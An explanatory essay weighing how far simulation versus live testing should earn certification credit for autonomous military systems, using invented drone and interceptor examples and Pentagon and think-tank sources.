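# Can cost, danger and rare failures justify certifying military autonomy mainly by simulation?

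## What certification credit means and how live and simulated tests earn it

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator (Department of Defense, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, 2025). Such a weapon has to pass tests before an armed force puts it into service. Some are live tests of the real system in the physical world, against real or stand-in targets. Others are simulations, in which a computer models some or all of the system, its surroundings or the enemy. A test programme may include a few dozen live runs and several million simulated ones, and specialists disagree about how much the simulated runs should count.

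Suppose an official has to say whether one such weapon may go into service. It is a small drone that circles over an area, looks for mobile air-defence radars, picks one and dives on it. One folder on the desk records 40 live flights over a desert range, in which the drone struck a radar 37 times and never attacked anything else. Another records five million simulated flights, with a hit rate of 93 per cent and 12 attacks on something that was not a radar. (The drone and its numbers are invented. In the United States three senior officials, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review a real autonomous weapon before it is fielded.)

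The official can learn a good deal from the live flights about whether the drone hits radars, but very little about how often it attacks the wrong thing. The simulated flights give a rate of 2.4 wrong attacks per million flights. Whether that figure may go on the certificate depends on whether it earns certification credit. Certification credit is an authority's acceptance of a piece of evidence as showing, wholly or partly, that a system meets a stated requirement. Credit always links one piece of evidence to one requirement. The 40 live flights might earn full credit for "hits a radar in the desert by day" and none for "does not attack a bus in a town", because there was no bus on the range.

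### Four uses of simulation

Evidence can be very useful to a test programme without earning certification credit. Simulation has four uses in testing, and they require quite different amounts of trust.

Testers can use simulation to design the live tests without counting any simulated result toward certification. If the simulated drone's hit rate barely changes with the wind but drops sharply when the sun is low, the team will fly more of its 40 sorties at dawn and dusk. The Department of Defense recommends using simulation to predict which live runs would add most to what testers know. A bad model can still do damage by leading the team away from the conditions in which the drone is weakest.

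Testers can also use simulation to find faults. Suppose that in nine of the 12 wrong attacks the drone mistook a lorry with a tall roof rack for a radar. Engineers can put such a lorry on the range and see whether the real drone makes the same mistake. Even a crude simulator can be good at finding faults, since the engineers check whatever it turns up. But a search that finds no faults is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulated world contains the things that would cause a failure.

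A bolder use of simulation is to extend live results to untested conditions. The team compares the simulator with the 40 desert flights, finds close agreement, runs it again for dusk, rain and farmland, and asks the official to accept those predicted hit rates too. The team is now claiming credit for the simulation, jointly with the live flights. The claim depends on the model being about as accurate over wet farmland as over dry sand, which the team cannot check using the desert flights.

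Finally, simulated results can replace live results as proof. The 40 live tests produced no wrong attacks. If the official writes a rate of 2.4 per million on the certificate, that claim rests entirely on the simulated flights.

So simulation is used to claim credit only when it extends or replaces live testing, and the line between those two uses is blurry. Simulating dusk after live flights at noon over the same desert is plainly an extension. Simulating a crowded port with decoys, jamming and civilian traffic after live flights over an empty desert draws so little on those flights that it is effectively a replacement. The Department of Defense advises its testers that simulation works best as a complement to live testing and that they should not view it as a replacement. That advice does not settle how far an extension may go.

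### Who tests, and who vouches for the simulator

In the United States the evidence comes from two stages of testing. In developmental testing, testers look for faults and check the system against its specifications while engineers can still change the design. In operational testing, military users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as the test range allows, to find out whether they can carry out their missions with it. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing for the Pentagon and gives the defence secretary and Congress an independent assessment.

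In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E says it wants to greatly reduce, if not eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to draw on data from the whole life of a programme. The operational assessment may then use results from a simulator that engineers built early on to find faults, and those results could count as proof towards certification credit.

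A procedure called verification, validation and accreditation guards against careless reuse. Verification checks that the program computes what its designers intended. Validation compares its results with the real world. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is good enough for a specific intended use, and the Pentagon requires it for every simulation that supports its decisions. An official might accredit the drone simulator for predicting flight paths but not for predicting what the drone's camera software will mistake for a radar.

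Accreditation alone does not earn credit. The simulator can be fully accredited for planning live tests without its results counting towards a requirement. Accrediting it as the source of the wrong-attack figure would be far harder. Someone would have to show that the simulated drone mistakes other objects for radars about as often as the real drone does, and the real drone has never done so in 40 flights. That comparison needs more live data, and the simulator was attractive because those data were missing.

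DOT&E values simulation because live operational tests across all combat scenarios are not feasible. That is a sound reason to want simulated evidence, but it is not evidence that a given simulator is accurate. The office therefore asks for continuous verification, validation and accreditation, and for statistical comparison of simulated predictions with physical tests.

The purpose of such a comparison is to find the reality gap, the difference between what a simulation shows and what the real system does in the same conditions. With 12 wrong attacks in five million simulated flights, sampling error puts the simulated rate between about 1.2 and 4.2 per million at 95 per cent confidence, and more runs would narrow that range. But because of the reality gap, the real rate could be a hundred times higher, and further runs of the same simulator would never reveal it.

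### From pure software to the test range

"Simulation" covers a range of set-ups, and the reality gap has different sources in each. At one end is constructive simulation, the Pentagon's term for set-ups in which everything is software, including any people in the scenario. It often runs faster than real time, which is how testers reach millions of runs. The Department of Defense recommends running the weapon's actual decision software in the simulator, rather than an approximation, where that is practical. But some decision software works properly only in real time, and the department warns that faster runs may then be less realistic. In real time, five million ten-minute simulated flights would take about 95 years on one machine, or five weeks on a thousand.

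Hardware-in-the-loop simulation brings in physical parts of the weapon. Engineers mount the drone's camera and flight computer on a bench and feed them computer-generated signals, so that real processing delays and real electronic noise enter the test. The scene in front of the camera is still synthetic. (The abbreviation HITL causes confusion here, because in the Pentagon's guidebook it stands for human-in-the-loop, an arrangement in which a person works with the autonomous system in a virtual world.)

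Mixed trials include more of the physical world. In live, virtual and constructive (LVC) testing, the live part is real systems in real places, the virtual part is real people operating simulated systems, and the constructive part is entities that exist only in software. Our drone might fly over a real range while its computer receives signals from a dozen simulated radars and a pilot in a ground simulator flies an escort aircraft.

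Live tests vary in realism. Developers often fly autonomy software on a substitute aircraft before they risk the real one, and the Department of Defense describes a progression from low-cost small drones to the X-62A VISTA, a complex fighter surrogate. Even when the weapon itself flies, the enemy is usually a substitute. Testers can use a threat surrogate, which is a physical stand-in for an enemy weapon, vehicle or sensor. In a mixed trial, they can also use a simulated threat, a computer model that analysts have usually built from intelligence. A live hit on a plywood radar is stronger evidence about how the drone behaves than about how a real radar would. Live results therefore also need an argument for their relevance, although they include the drone's physical behaviour without anyone having to model it.

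### Why learned autonomy is harder to test

Everything so far also applies to an ordinary guided missile. The special difficulty comes with learned autonomy, which is software that acts without continuous human control and gets at least some of its behaviour from training on data.

Physics lets testers infer how a conventional weapon will perform between the conditions they tested. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, gives the example of an aircraft's flight envelope. Engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to fly a few points near the edge of the envelope and infer that the aircraft is safe everywhere inside it. Testers have no comparable law for a trained classifier. It may perform well at two tested points and badly halfway between them, because its output depends on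 a feature of the scene that the testers never thought to vary.

Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained and tested where the ground rises at the edge of the road, as it does at a kerb. The car may learn to treat the rise as the edge. If it does, it will pass every test in that region but drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. They point out that the car behaves consistently throughout, and that the testers were wrong about what it was responding to.

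Large numbers of simulated runs do not automatically show how a system handles conditions missing from the simulator. If every simulated road has a kerb, even five million drives won't show whether the car can find the edge of a road without one. Removing the kerbs is easy in a simulator, but somebody has to think of it or write a search program that varies the terrain.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, another study from the same institute, that testers cannot sample the possible situations at random, as a pollster samples voters. There are far too many combinations of sensor inputs, memory contents, mission and courses of action to test them all, and sampling them properly would require knowing how often each will occur in use. For autonomous systems, that distribution is likely to be unknown even before an enemy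 starts to interfere.

Both studies look for a solution in the system's internal workings. Sparrow and colleagues want instruments that record what the system perceived, how it reasoned and why it selected an action, so that testers can tell whether a failure came from a faulty camera or a bad decision. Porter and colleagues want testers to obtain a model of what drives the system's decisions, validate it, and then use it much as engineers use aerodynamics. That is easier when the software consists of separate, readable modules than when it is one large neural network. A validated model would let testers draw broader conclusions from both live and simulated tests. Five years later, the Department of Defense still listed unknown performance in untested situations among the risks of opaque software, so testers cannot yet assume they will have such a model.

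Some autonomous weapons don't have this problem. Porter and colleagues count a pressure-activated landmine as autonomous because it decides for itself when it has a target, and everyone understands exactly how it decides. Nobody needs a test campaign to establish that it cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one.

Learned autonomy also takes over judgements that operators used to make. A soldier who picks a target for a conventional missile also declines to fire at many other things, without a written rule for each. Sparrow and colleagues observe that testers must now provide explicit assurance against failures that human training and common sense used to prevent. Testers therefore have more to test, and nobody can be sure that their list is complete.

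### Hitting the target and sparing everything else

A performance requirement sets how often the weapon must do its job. Our drone, for instance, might have to strike a radar in at least 90 per cent of flights. A safety requirement limits how often the weapon may do something unacceptable, for example attack anything other than a radar in no more than one flight in 100,000. The Pentagon calls such an attack an unintended engagement.

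The two requirements can conflict. If the developers make the drone attack only at very high confidence, both wrong attacks and hits will become rarer. A drone that never attacks satisfies the safety requirement perfectly. An overall success rate can hide this trade-off, so each requirement needs its own evidence. Porter and colleagues think traditional measures such as the probability of a hit will probably suffice for a weapon that strikes targets a human has specified, but not necessarily for one that identifies targets itself.

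A failure rate also depends on the unit it is measured in. A drone that flies over 200 vehicles on each sortie has 200 chances to pick the wrong one, so its failure rate per vehicle is about 200 times smaller than its failure rate per flight. If a developer uses the per-vehicle rate to meet a per-flight requirement, the weapon will look about 200 times safer than it is.

Forty live flights provide reasonable evidence about the performance requirement but, on their own, almost none about the safety requirement. A drone that attacked the wrong thing once in every 1,000 flights, a hundred times more often than the safety requirement allows, would still have about a 96% chance of completing 40 flights without a wrong attack. According to the Department of Defense, proving a system safe is difficult because it means proving that hazards are absent, and it is much easier to prove that something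 exists than that it does not.

A single failure rate does not show whether failures will happen together. This matters for learned software because drones that share a design and training will tend to share blind spots. Sparrow and colleagues warn of identical, possibly simultaneous, failures across an operating force. Wrong attacks that occur once in 100,000 flights, at random over several years, pose a different danger from a whole squadron mistaking the same type of lorry for a radar on the same afternoon.

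Armed forces already accept some safety claims that no live trial could demonstrate. They field systems containing explosives after analysts put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, and Sparrow and colleagues note that testing to statistical significance at such levels is infeasible. The researchers propose treating autonomy the same way, by combining all the available evidence into one argument that the system is dependable. This precedent supports giving credit to evidence other than live trials, but its support is weaker when that evidence comes from a simulator of learned software. An explosives analysis can draw on the known behaviour of chemicals, fuzes and mechanical locks, and there is no comparable knowledge of causes for a trained classifier.

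## The case for letting simulation carry most of the evidence

Advocates of simulation believe testers can learn how a weapon behaves by repeatedly checking a model against live tests. Werner, Hobson and Demirjian, of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), make this case in *Data-Driven Modeling and Simulation to Test the Internet of War Things* (2023). They argue that environmental, fiscal, safety, classification and ethical constraints rule out comprehensive live tests of the systems now in development, and so "our evaluations will become more dependent on modeling and simulation".

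All five constraints apply to the radar-hunting drone. Its warhead can start a brush fire on the range. Every sortie costs money, though a bigger budget would pay for more of them. A drone that chooses its own target might attack the camera crew. Flying it against the newest jammer in the open air may expose how the jammer works to foreign satellites. And nobody may send an armed drone into a town to see whether it attacks a bus, whatever the budget.

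The three officials were writing about multi-domain warfare, in which ships, aircraft, satellites and ground units fight as one network. Such a network is harder to fit on a test range than a single small drone. A learned weapon is difficult to test more because of the variety of scenes it may meet than because of the size of the battle, so the officials' argument needs some extra support before it applies to autonomy.

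### Predict, live test, refine

One proposal is a loop called "predict, live test, refine". Testers use a simulation model to predict the result of a live test, run the test, correct the model where it was wrong, and repeat this for as long as the weapon is in service.

Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will hit its target radar in 70 per cent of flights at dusk. The team flies ten times at dusk and gets four hits. If the prediction were right, four or fewer hits would occur in only about one in 20 such trials, so the engineers look for a cause and find that the real lens flares more than the simulated one. They fix the lens model and predict the next round. Because they commit to a prediction before each flight, they can't simply tune the model to a result they already know.

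Werner (2023), in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E*, goes further and argues that such a model can be credible in conditions where nobody has tested the weapon. He was the test office's chief scientist at the time, and he takes his examples from two other agencies. At NASA's Langley centre, engineers test small model aircraft in a wind tunnel and use a computer model of airflow to scale the results up to full size. They calibrate the computer model with tunnel data and use it to decide which airflows to test next. Once the full-size aircraft exists, they can compare its measured performance with the prediction.

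His other example is nuclear weapons. The United States stopped live underground tests in the 1990s, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has since vouched for the stockpile with simulations. Its scientists build these on well-known physics and check them against current experiments and the records of old explosions. This is the advocates' best precedent, because simulation here does replace a live test. But the nuclear scientists inherited decades of live results, while the drone's developers have 40 flights and no established physics to predict what the camera software will detect.

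Werner says that testers can assess performance outside the tested conditions by combining a limited number of live observations with "firmly-established physical laws". His argument is strong where such laws exist, but he gives no example of predicting the judgement of trained software.

He also wants every simulated result to include a statement of its uncertainty. In a 2022 case study of a notional missile, he treated the statistical uncertainty of a small live sample as a systematic uncertainty in the simulation, one that more runs do not reduce. In the drone example, five million simulated flights give a hit rate of 93 per cent, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points. But the 40 live flights produced 37 hits, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 80 to 98 per cent for the true rate. If the engineers tuned the simulator to match those 40 flights and have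 no other check on it, the simulated rate is about as uncertain as the live one, however many times they run it.

### How far the comparison with Kepler holds

Werner, Hobson and Demirjian of DOT&E compare a well-tested model to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Kepler derived his laws from years of recorded observations, and astronomers could then predict where Mars would be without watching it every night. The three argue that once enough live data have validated a model, testers can likewise rely on it without collecting more.

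This is fair for part of the drone. Its glide path, the radar's signal and the light falling on the camera all obey physical laws that are the same in war as on the range. But unlike the orbit of Mars, which has barely changed since Kepler's day, the drone's software changes when developers retrain it on new images, and the new version may have blind spots that the old one lacked. The 40 flights are then evidence only about the old version.

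An advocate can reasonably answer that frequent retraining is, if anything, a reason to simulate more. The simulator models the world, and the drone's actual software runs inside it. When the software changes, the team can load the new version into the same simulated world and repeat all five million flights, which it could never do on the range.

The answer works as long as the simulated world is accurate in every respect that the new version responds to. Suppose the simulator renders canvas a little too smoothly. The old software ignored texture, so simulated and live results agreed and the team declared the simulator valid. The retrained software uses texture to tell a radar from a covered lorry, so the same flaw now produces wrong predictions. The team needs new live data to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the new version.

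Some software may keep learning after it enters service. The Department of Defense says that test results for such a system are only a snapshot, although it adds that such learning is not yet widespread. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and may then avoid brown ground it should cross.

Conditions also change, even when the software doesn't. The department notes that engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and that crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous aircraft built to navigate by GPS in a small war might have to work in a large one where the enemy jams GPS. An enemy will also look for conditions that the model gets wrong. The department therefore asks for continuing validation to confirm that the models inside an autonomous system still fit its surroundings,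 which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a model that needs no more data.

Werner is less confident than the Kepler comparison suggests. He points out that even Newton's laws failed near the speed of light and at microscopic distances, and he concedes that "real-world combat data may prove our models wrong despite our best efforts". He recommends having the means ready to correct a model quickly. That is sensible advice for a force already at war, but it is less help to an official who must certify a system before it is used, because corrections based on combat data come after the wrong attacks have happened.

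### Trillions of scenarios

The coverage argument deals directly with learned software. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems lists 25 factors in the weather, terrain and background clutter that may affect such a system, from sun angle and wind to snow, wildlife and bystanders. If each factor had only three settings, there would be about 850 billion combinations, and a team flying one live test a minute, day and night, would need about 1.6 million years to test them all. Friendly forces and the enemy's choices would add more combinations. The department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily run to billions or trillions of combinations.

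The department contrasts this with simulation that runs faster than real time on powerful computers, which it says can examine the software "over trillions of scenarios". A trillion ten-minute drone flights add up to 19 million years of flying. If 100,000 machines each simulated flights a thousand times faster than real time, they would finish in about ten weeks. If the drone's software worked properly only in real time, the same machines would need 190 years.

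Faster simulations are also less accurate. The department says that methods can examine many circumstances only by making simplifying assumptions, and that the most accurate tests cannot examine many. One cause, according to Werner, is that logic that takes under a microsecond on a weapon's specialised circuits may take 50 microseconds or more on an ordinary processor. He suggests putting the real circuits into the simulation and then using machine learning to derive simpler models that run in real time. Those models only approximate the detailed simulation, so they need to be validated too. The simulator that runs a trillion scenarios is therefore unlikely to be the one that best matched the live flights.

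Testers don't need to run every combination. If the drone's mistakes depend on at most two factors at a time, such as low sun with snow, a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings of all 25 factors. That may be enough for many conventional weapons, but a mistake by learned software might require five factors at once, and testers have no theory to predict how many. The choice of runs matters as much as their number. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) warns that the experimental design determines what information testers can gather, and that decisions based on simulation depend greatly on that information and its analysis.

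The coverage argument is hard to reconcile with the Kepler comparison. Testers need wide coverage because they have no laws that predict how trained software behaves, whereas Kepler's laws are useful because they make it unnecessary to check every case. An advocate who wants to use both has to treat the software separately from the rest of the weapon. Physical laws describe the airframe, radio waves and light, so the simulator can calculate what reaches the sensors in places where nobody has flown. Testers then run the trained software on as many of those calculated scenes as they can. This is the most convincing version of the case for simulation, but it depends on the scenes being realistic. Testers can calculate the glare on a wet road from physics, but physics is little help in predicting how civilians park their lorries or where an enemy will put a decoy.

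### Support from the services and from industry

Serving officials have endorsed a larger role for simulation, though usually alongside live tests. *Developing Lethality*, from the US Air Force Test Center, which assesses aircraft and weapons, sets out the center's plan for a "Digital Thread", a shared framework that joins simulation, ground tests and flight tests in a continuous cycle. "We don't just test a system once and walk away," says Major General Scott Cain, who commands the center. In *AFTC reshapes developmental test for faster capability delivery*, the center's leaders complain that a programme might reach flight tests without having connected the lessons of its earlier simulations and ground tests.

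They want to use simulation earlier and use more of its results, but they still run flight tests. In *Flight Test*, the last part of the series on the Digital Thread, Cloys describes flight as the stage at which Air Force testers prove that a missile or software works as intended.

Applied Intuition, which sells simulation tools for autonomous vehicles, argues more boldly in *Autonomy Industrial Base* that physical exercises happen a few times a year and test only a fraction of the missions needed to prove capability and safety. The company profits if the Pentagon agrees, and even if it is right about exercises, that does not show its simulator is accurate. It also advertises more than 1,000 representative concepts of operation for testing uncrewed vehicles. A customer would have to vary each one a billion times to reach a trillion scenarios, and every variation would still lack whatever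 the original left out.

Other officials are taking the opposite approach. Project Agincourt is a Pentagon initiative to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in an October 2026 letter about the project that the military would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. They added that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

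### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for simulation runs as follows.

1. An official should approve an autonomous weapon only on evidence about the whole range of conditions in which it will operate.
2. For a weapon with learned software, that range includes billions or trillions of combinations, and success in two of them does not guarantee success in between.
3. Environmental, fiscal, safety, classification and ethical constraints limit live tests to a tiny share of the combinations.
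4. Simulation can run through a far larger share.
5. Therefore most of the evidence must come from simulation.

The facts about live testing are hard to dispute, though the size of each constraint varies by weapon. The opening premise is easier to challenge, because an official can also narrow the conditions a certificate covers. A certificate that allows the drone to operate only over empty desert by day needs no evidence about ports. Commanders will dislike such a certificate, but it is an alternative to trusting the simulator.

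On a modest reading, the conclusion is that the programme should simulate far more than it does now, mainly to find faults and choose live tests. The premises support this well. The Department of Defense recommends a version of this approach, in which testers run large batches of simulations, set aside conditions where the software will obviously succeed or fail, and use their expensive, accurate tests on the rest. If the results of those tests differ from the simulated ones, the department tells testers to suspect the simulation and repair it.

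On a strong reading, the official should accept simulated results, such as the drone's rate of wrong attacks, as proof in place of live ones. The premises don't support this, because they concern only how many conditions each method can test. The argument also needs the premise that the simulation is accurate where live data are absent.

The Kepler comparison only partly supplies that premise for learned software. Testers can gather other support for it by using the simulator to predict results in conditions not used to tune it, flying a few of them, and moving step by step further from the original desert. If the predictions hold over scrub, farmland and then snow, it becomes more reasonable to trust them over marsh. The Institute for Defense Analyses recommends planning these checks in advance, with designed experiments to determine which live and simulated data the validation needs, and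 formal statistical tests to compare them. This is practical for hit rates but not for wrong attacks, which are too rare to show up in a handful of live flights in each new place.

A developer can also try to make the missing premise matter less by using runtime assurance, an onboard monitor that steps in when the software is about to exceed set limits. The Department of Defense says that certification can rest on weaker evidence if the monitor has been validated. A monitor could reliably stop the drone from attacking outside a mapped area. But to stop it from attacking a lorry inside that area, the monitor would itself have to tell lorries from radars, and the official would need evidence of how often it gets that wrong.

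Advocates of the strong conclusion still have one reply that their critics should take seriously. An official who ignores the simulator and approves the drone for farmland based on 40 desert flights is also extrapolating, with a cruder model that assumes farmland makes no difference. A simulator that at least represents mud, hedges and tractors will probably give a better estimate, so it would be odd to reject the simulated figure as unproven but accept the desert figure. If the official has to decide about farmland today, they should consider the simulated figure. But the best available estimate may still be too poor to justify certification, and the official can approve the drone for the desert alone until someone has flown it over a farm.

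## The case for live tests as the anchor, and for credit claim by claim

An advocate of live tests would not let the official approve the drone for farmland until someone had flown it over a farm. On this view, every decision to field a weapon must be based on trials of the real weapon under realistic conditions, and simulation only extends their results.

Douglas Schmidt and Nickolas Guertin, the last two directors of DOT&E before the defence secretary cut the office sharply in 2025, come close to this position. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they warn that a contractor's report can make a weapon look ready when it has a serious flaw, and they say that independent operational testers have repeatedly found flaws that others missed. They welcome simulation as a way to stretch scarce testers and range time, but they see few programmes that have used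 models for true operational testing in a changing battle.

Carmakers routinely test software virtually, and Schmidt and Guertin name Applied Intuition as a company that thrives on it. But they argue that a car has to work with only a limited set of other things, while a weapon has to work with equipment from many contractors and against an enemy who adapts.

In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, a longer paper written with the software engineer John Robert, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) say that the Pentagon cannot "simulate its way out of live testing" until confidence in the models improves substantially. Better simulators could therefore change their judgement. They are also defending the work of an office they used to run, although running it gave them a close view of how weapons fail in trials.

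### Failures that nobody modelled

The main argument for live tests is that they expose failures nobody thought to model. In its fiscal 2024 annual report, DOT&E calls realistic operational conditions the "cornerstone of defensible T&E" (test and evaluation) and says that operational tests routinely reveal new ways for systems to fail.

A simulated drone can fail only from causes that somebody has put into the simulation, whereas a drone on a range is also exposed to causes nobody thought of. Suppose the shock of launch tilts the radar-hunting drone's camera by half a degree. If no engineer has modelled a loose camera mount, all five million simulated flights will use a perfectly aligned camera, but the live team will see the drone miss to the left on the first morning.

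But a live test can reveal only the failures that conditions on the range trigger. The desert had no buses, so the 40 live flights could not reveal a tendency to attack them. Operational tests also come late and put soldiers at the controls instead of engineers, and some failures may appear for those reasons rather than because the test is live. DOT&E's argument would be stronger with a count of how many of these failures a good simulation would have caught first.

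Schmidt and Guertin's examples have the same weakness. They report that troops received a drone that could not link with a Navy ship, and an AI guidance system that failed under jamming. These cases show that there was too little testing. A simulator that included the ship's radio and the jammer might have found both faults.

A second argument is that a developer's simulation shares the developer's assumptions. If the engineers wrongly believe that no lorry looks much like a radar, they will omit radar-like lorries from both the training images and the simulated roads. The software will then do well in the simulator, but the official will learn little from that, because the test leaves out the same lorries as the training did.

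The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. These remove the developer's private assumptions but not those that the government shares. *How Much Testing is Enough?* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019), a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, notes that models of enemy weapons can rest on the modeller's own best judgement as well as on intelligence. Live tests don't fully avoid this problem, since engineers who build a physical copy of an enemy weapon from the same intelligence will reproduce its errors.

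Schmidt and Guertin add that even small modelling errors can produce "rosy outcomes" that collapse under the stress of combat. Simulators mostly go wrong by leaving things out, and much of what they leave out of a battle, such as dust, jamming and tired operators, makes the weapon's job harder. So although errors could make a weapon look worse than it is, they are more likely to make it look better.

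### How far simulation may extend a live result

Advocates of live tests still give simulation a large role. DOT&E says in the same report that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately test the complexity of software and AI. It wants digital models validated with live data from training exercises and operations as well as from tests.

The office has also accepted simulated evidence for a major decision. The Joint Simulation Environment is a physics-based simulation of air combat for the F-35 fighter. According to DOT&E, it made adequate testing of the aircraft possible by presenting dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in the open air. Schmidt and Guertin call it both a gold standard and a warning. The first team underestimated what a credible simulation would require, and the programme started again with a new design. By the time the new version was in use, the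 manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults testers then found cost more to fix.

So a live anchor has to mean validating the simulator with live data, not matching every simulated result with a live one. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E goes a little further and promises to advocate "credible, virtual OT&E" (operational test and evaluation), still checked against physical tests.

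This leaves open how far testers can rely on a simulator outside the conditions covered by its live data. Schmidt and Guertin want testers to test and accredit their tools as rigorously as the weapons, but someone still has to decide how much credit to give the simulator's results for each use.

### One argument from many kinds of evidence

The rival position centres certification on that decision. The official considers each claim about the weapon separately and asks what evidence would support it. Both live and simulated results may receive credit, and neither has automatic priority.

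The Department of Defense provides the basis for this in its 2025 guidebook, which is advice to testers and not an order. It says that no single method of testing autonomy can produce enough evidence for a comprehensive assurance argument. That rules out certification by simulation alone, and by live trials alone as well. The department describes ten sources of evidence that a test team might combine. Besides simulations and live trials, they include:

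- an automated search of the source code for inputs that lead to unacceptable outputs;
- mathematical analysis that guarantees how an algorithm will perform;
- real-time tests of the software on the computer it will use in service;
- trials in which operators work with the system through simulators.

The department recommends combining such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The developer starts with a broad claim, splits it into smaller ones until tests or analysis can support each one, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. The developer must also look for and answer defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

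Consider an interceptor, a small drone that takes off when a base detects an incoming attack drone, picks out the attacker and rams it. (This one is invented too.) The developer claims that if an operator orders it to abort two seconds before impact, it will miss. That claim splits into three:

1. The order reaches the interceptor within 0.3 seconds.
2. The flight computer starts a turn within another 0.2 seconds.
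3. The interceptor can turn sharply enough in the remaining 1.5 seconds.

Radio trials on the range can support the claim about the order, and bench tests of the real computer can support the claim about its response. Most of the rest follows from physics. An interceptor that accelerates sideways at three times the force of gravity moves about 33 metres in 1.5 seconds, and a few flights can confirm the figure. One defeater is that the computer might respond more slowly when tracking six attackers at once. If the engineers timed it with only one, they have to repeat the test with six.

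An official who sees the argument laid out like this can tell which parts depend on simulation. But the department concedes that assurance cases take a lot of time and money, and that it is hard to judge how much confidence a whole case deserves. Suppose a case depends on ten claims all being true, and the official is 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the official should be only about 60 per cent sure of the whole case.

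An advocate of live tests can also object that a list of defeaters, like a simulator, is limited by the imagination of whoever writes it. Nobody would have listed the loose camera mount, for example. This is a good objection, and it gives an official who decides claim by claim a reason to fly the weapon even when the written argument looks complete.

### Mixed advice on simulation

The department gives conflicting advice on simulation. It calls simulation a complement to live testing, and warns that relying too much on simulated results may lead to unexpected performance problems in the real world and that a simulator's assumptions can leave gaps in testing. Yet in the same chapter it says that simulation ensures comprehensive testing by "offering a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases".

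A developer who wants credit for five million simulated flights could quote that last sentence, and a sceptical official could quote the warnings. The two are compatible only if the sentence is read narrowly, to mean that simulation lets testers run any condition they can describe. That is useful, but many conditions are edge cases because nobody described them beforehand.

Wojton and colleagues look back at a 1994 symposium that asked how much testing is enough, and conclude that no single approach can answer the question. They rate progress since then as substantial in combining simulation with testing, but minimal in artificial intelligence and autonomy. Models had become far more sophisticated, they write, but testers could not necessarily work out from that how much live testing they still needed. In memos of 2016 and 2017, DOT&E had already told testers that expert review of a simulation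 is useful but not sufficient alone, but Wojton and colleagues found that quantitative validation was still not the universal standard.

That review dates from 2019. In December 2024 DOT&E issued the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which it calls a starting point.

Josh Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly with shared models of enemy systems, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. Live tests from many programmes would check a shared simulator, and developers would no longer build the simulators used to judge their own systems. But an error in a shared model of an enemy jammer would mislead every programme that used it.

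Wallin also wants the Pentagon to adapt its test safety policies, because a failure in an uncrewed system poses a different risk to human life from one in a crewed aircraft. Such a change could make live trials easier to arrange and reduce the amount of testing that has to be done in simulation.

At the study's launch, covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Wallin described an autonomous dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The program easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation. An official giving credit claim by claim could count that result as evidence about the program's tactics, but not as evidence that it can control a real jet.

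In its model practices for military AI, CNAS (2024) had already recommended that test plans state when and how much testers will use simulation and how they will validate it. Such a plan commits the developer before the results arrive. Without one, a team that ran short of live data could decide afterward that the simulator had been good enough. The same practices call for tests under real-world conditions, so CNAS doesn't treat a careful plan as a substitute for live tests.

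### Five claims about one interceptor

Suppose the interceptor's developers can afford 60 live flights and several million simulated ones. They make five claims:

1. Flight stability: the interceptor stays under control in winds of up to 50 kilometres an hour.
2. Target recognition: it recognises an attack drone from 500 metres away in at least 90 per cent of approaches.
3. Behaviour after loss of communications: when it loses radio contact, it breaks off and lands in a set area at least 99 per cent of the time.
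4. Abort on command: it obeys an order to abort, given two seconds before impact, at least 99 per cent of the time.
5. Wrong-target engagement: it attacks something other than an attack drone on no more than one flight in 100,000.

The two approaches differ little on **flight stability**. An advocate of live tests would want soldiers to launch production models in strong, gusty wind, and would use simulation to choose the most demanding conditions. An official who decides claim by claim would accept simulated results for winds between those tested, once a few flights near the limit had matched the predictions. Aerodynamics justifies relying on those results for a conventional autopilot. If a trained neural network moved the control surfaces, the official would ask for more flights.

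Live tests can also measure **target recognition**. If the interceptor makes one approach per flight and recognises the target in 59 of the 60 flights, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is above 92 per cent. But that rate is an average over the conditions in which it flew. If only ten of the approaches were in rain, the failure rate in rain could still be about 26 per cent even if all ten succeeded.

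An advocate of live tests would fly more tests in the rain or certify the interceptor for dry weather only. An official who gives credit claim by claim could also accept simulated tests in rain, if the simulator has correctly predicted live results in conditions that nobody used to tune it. The official would also want evidence from whole chases. CNAS warns that a module's technical measures may not correlate with performance in operations. For example, software that labels single pictures well may still lose a target that dives behind trees.

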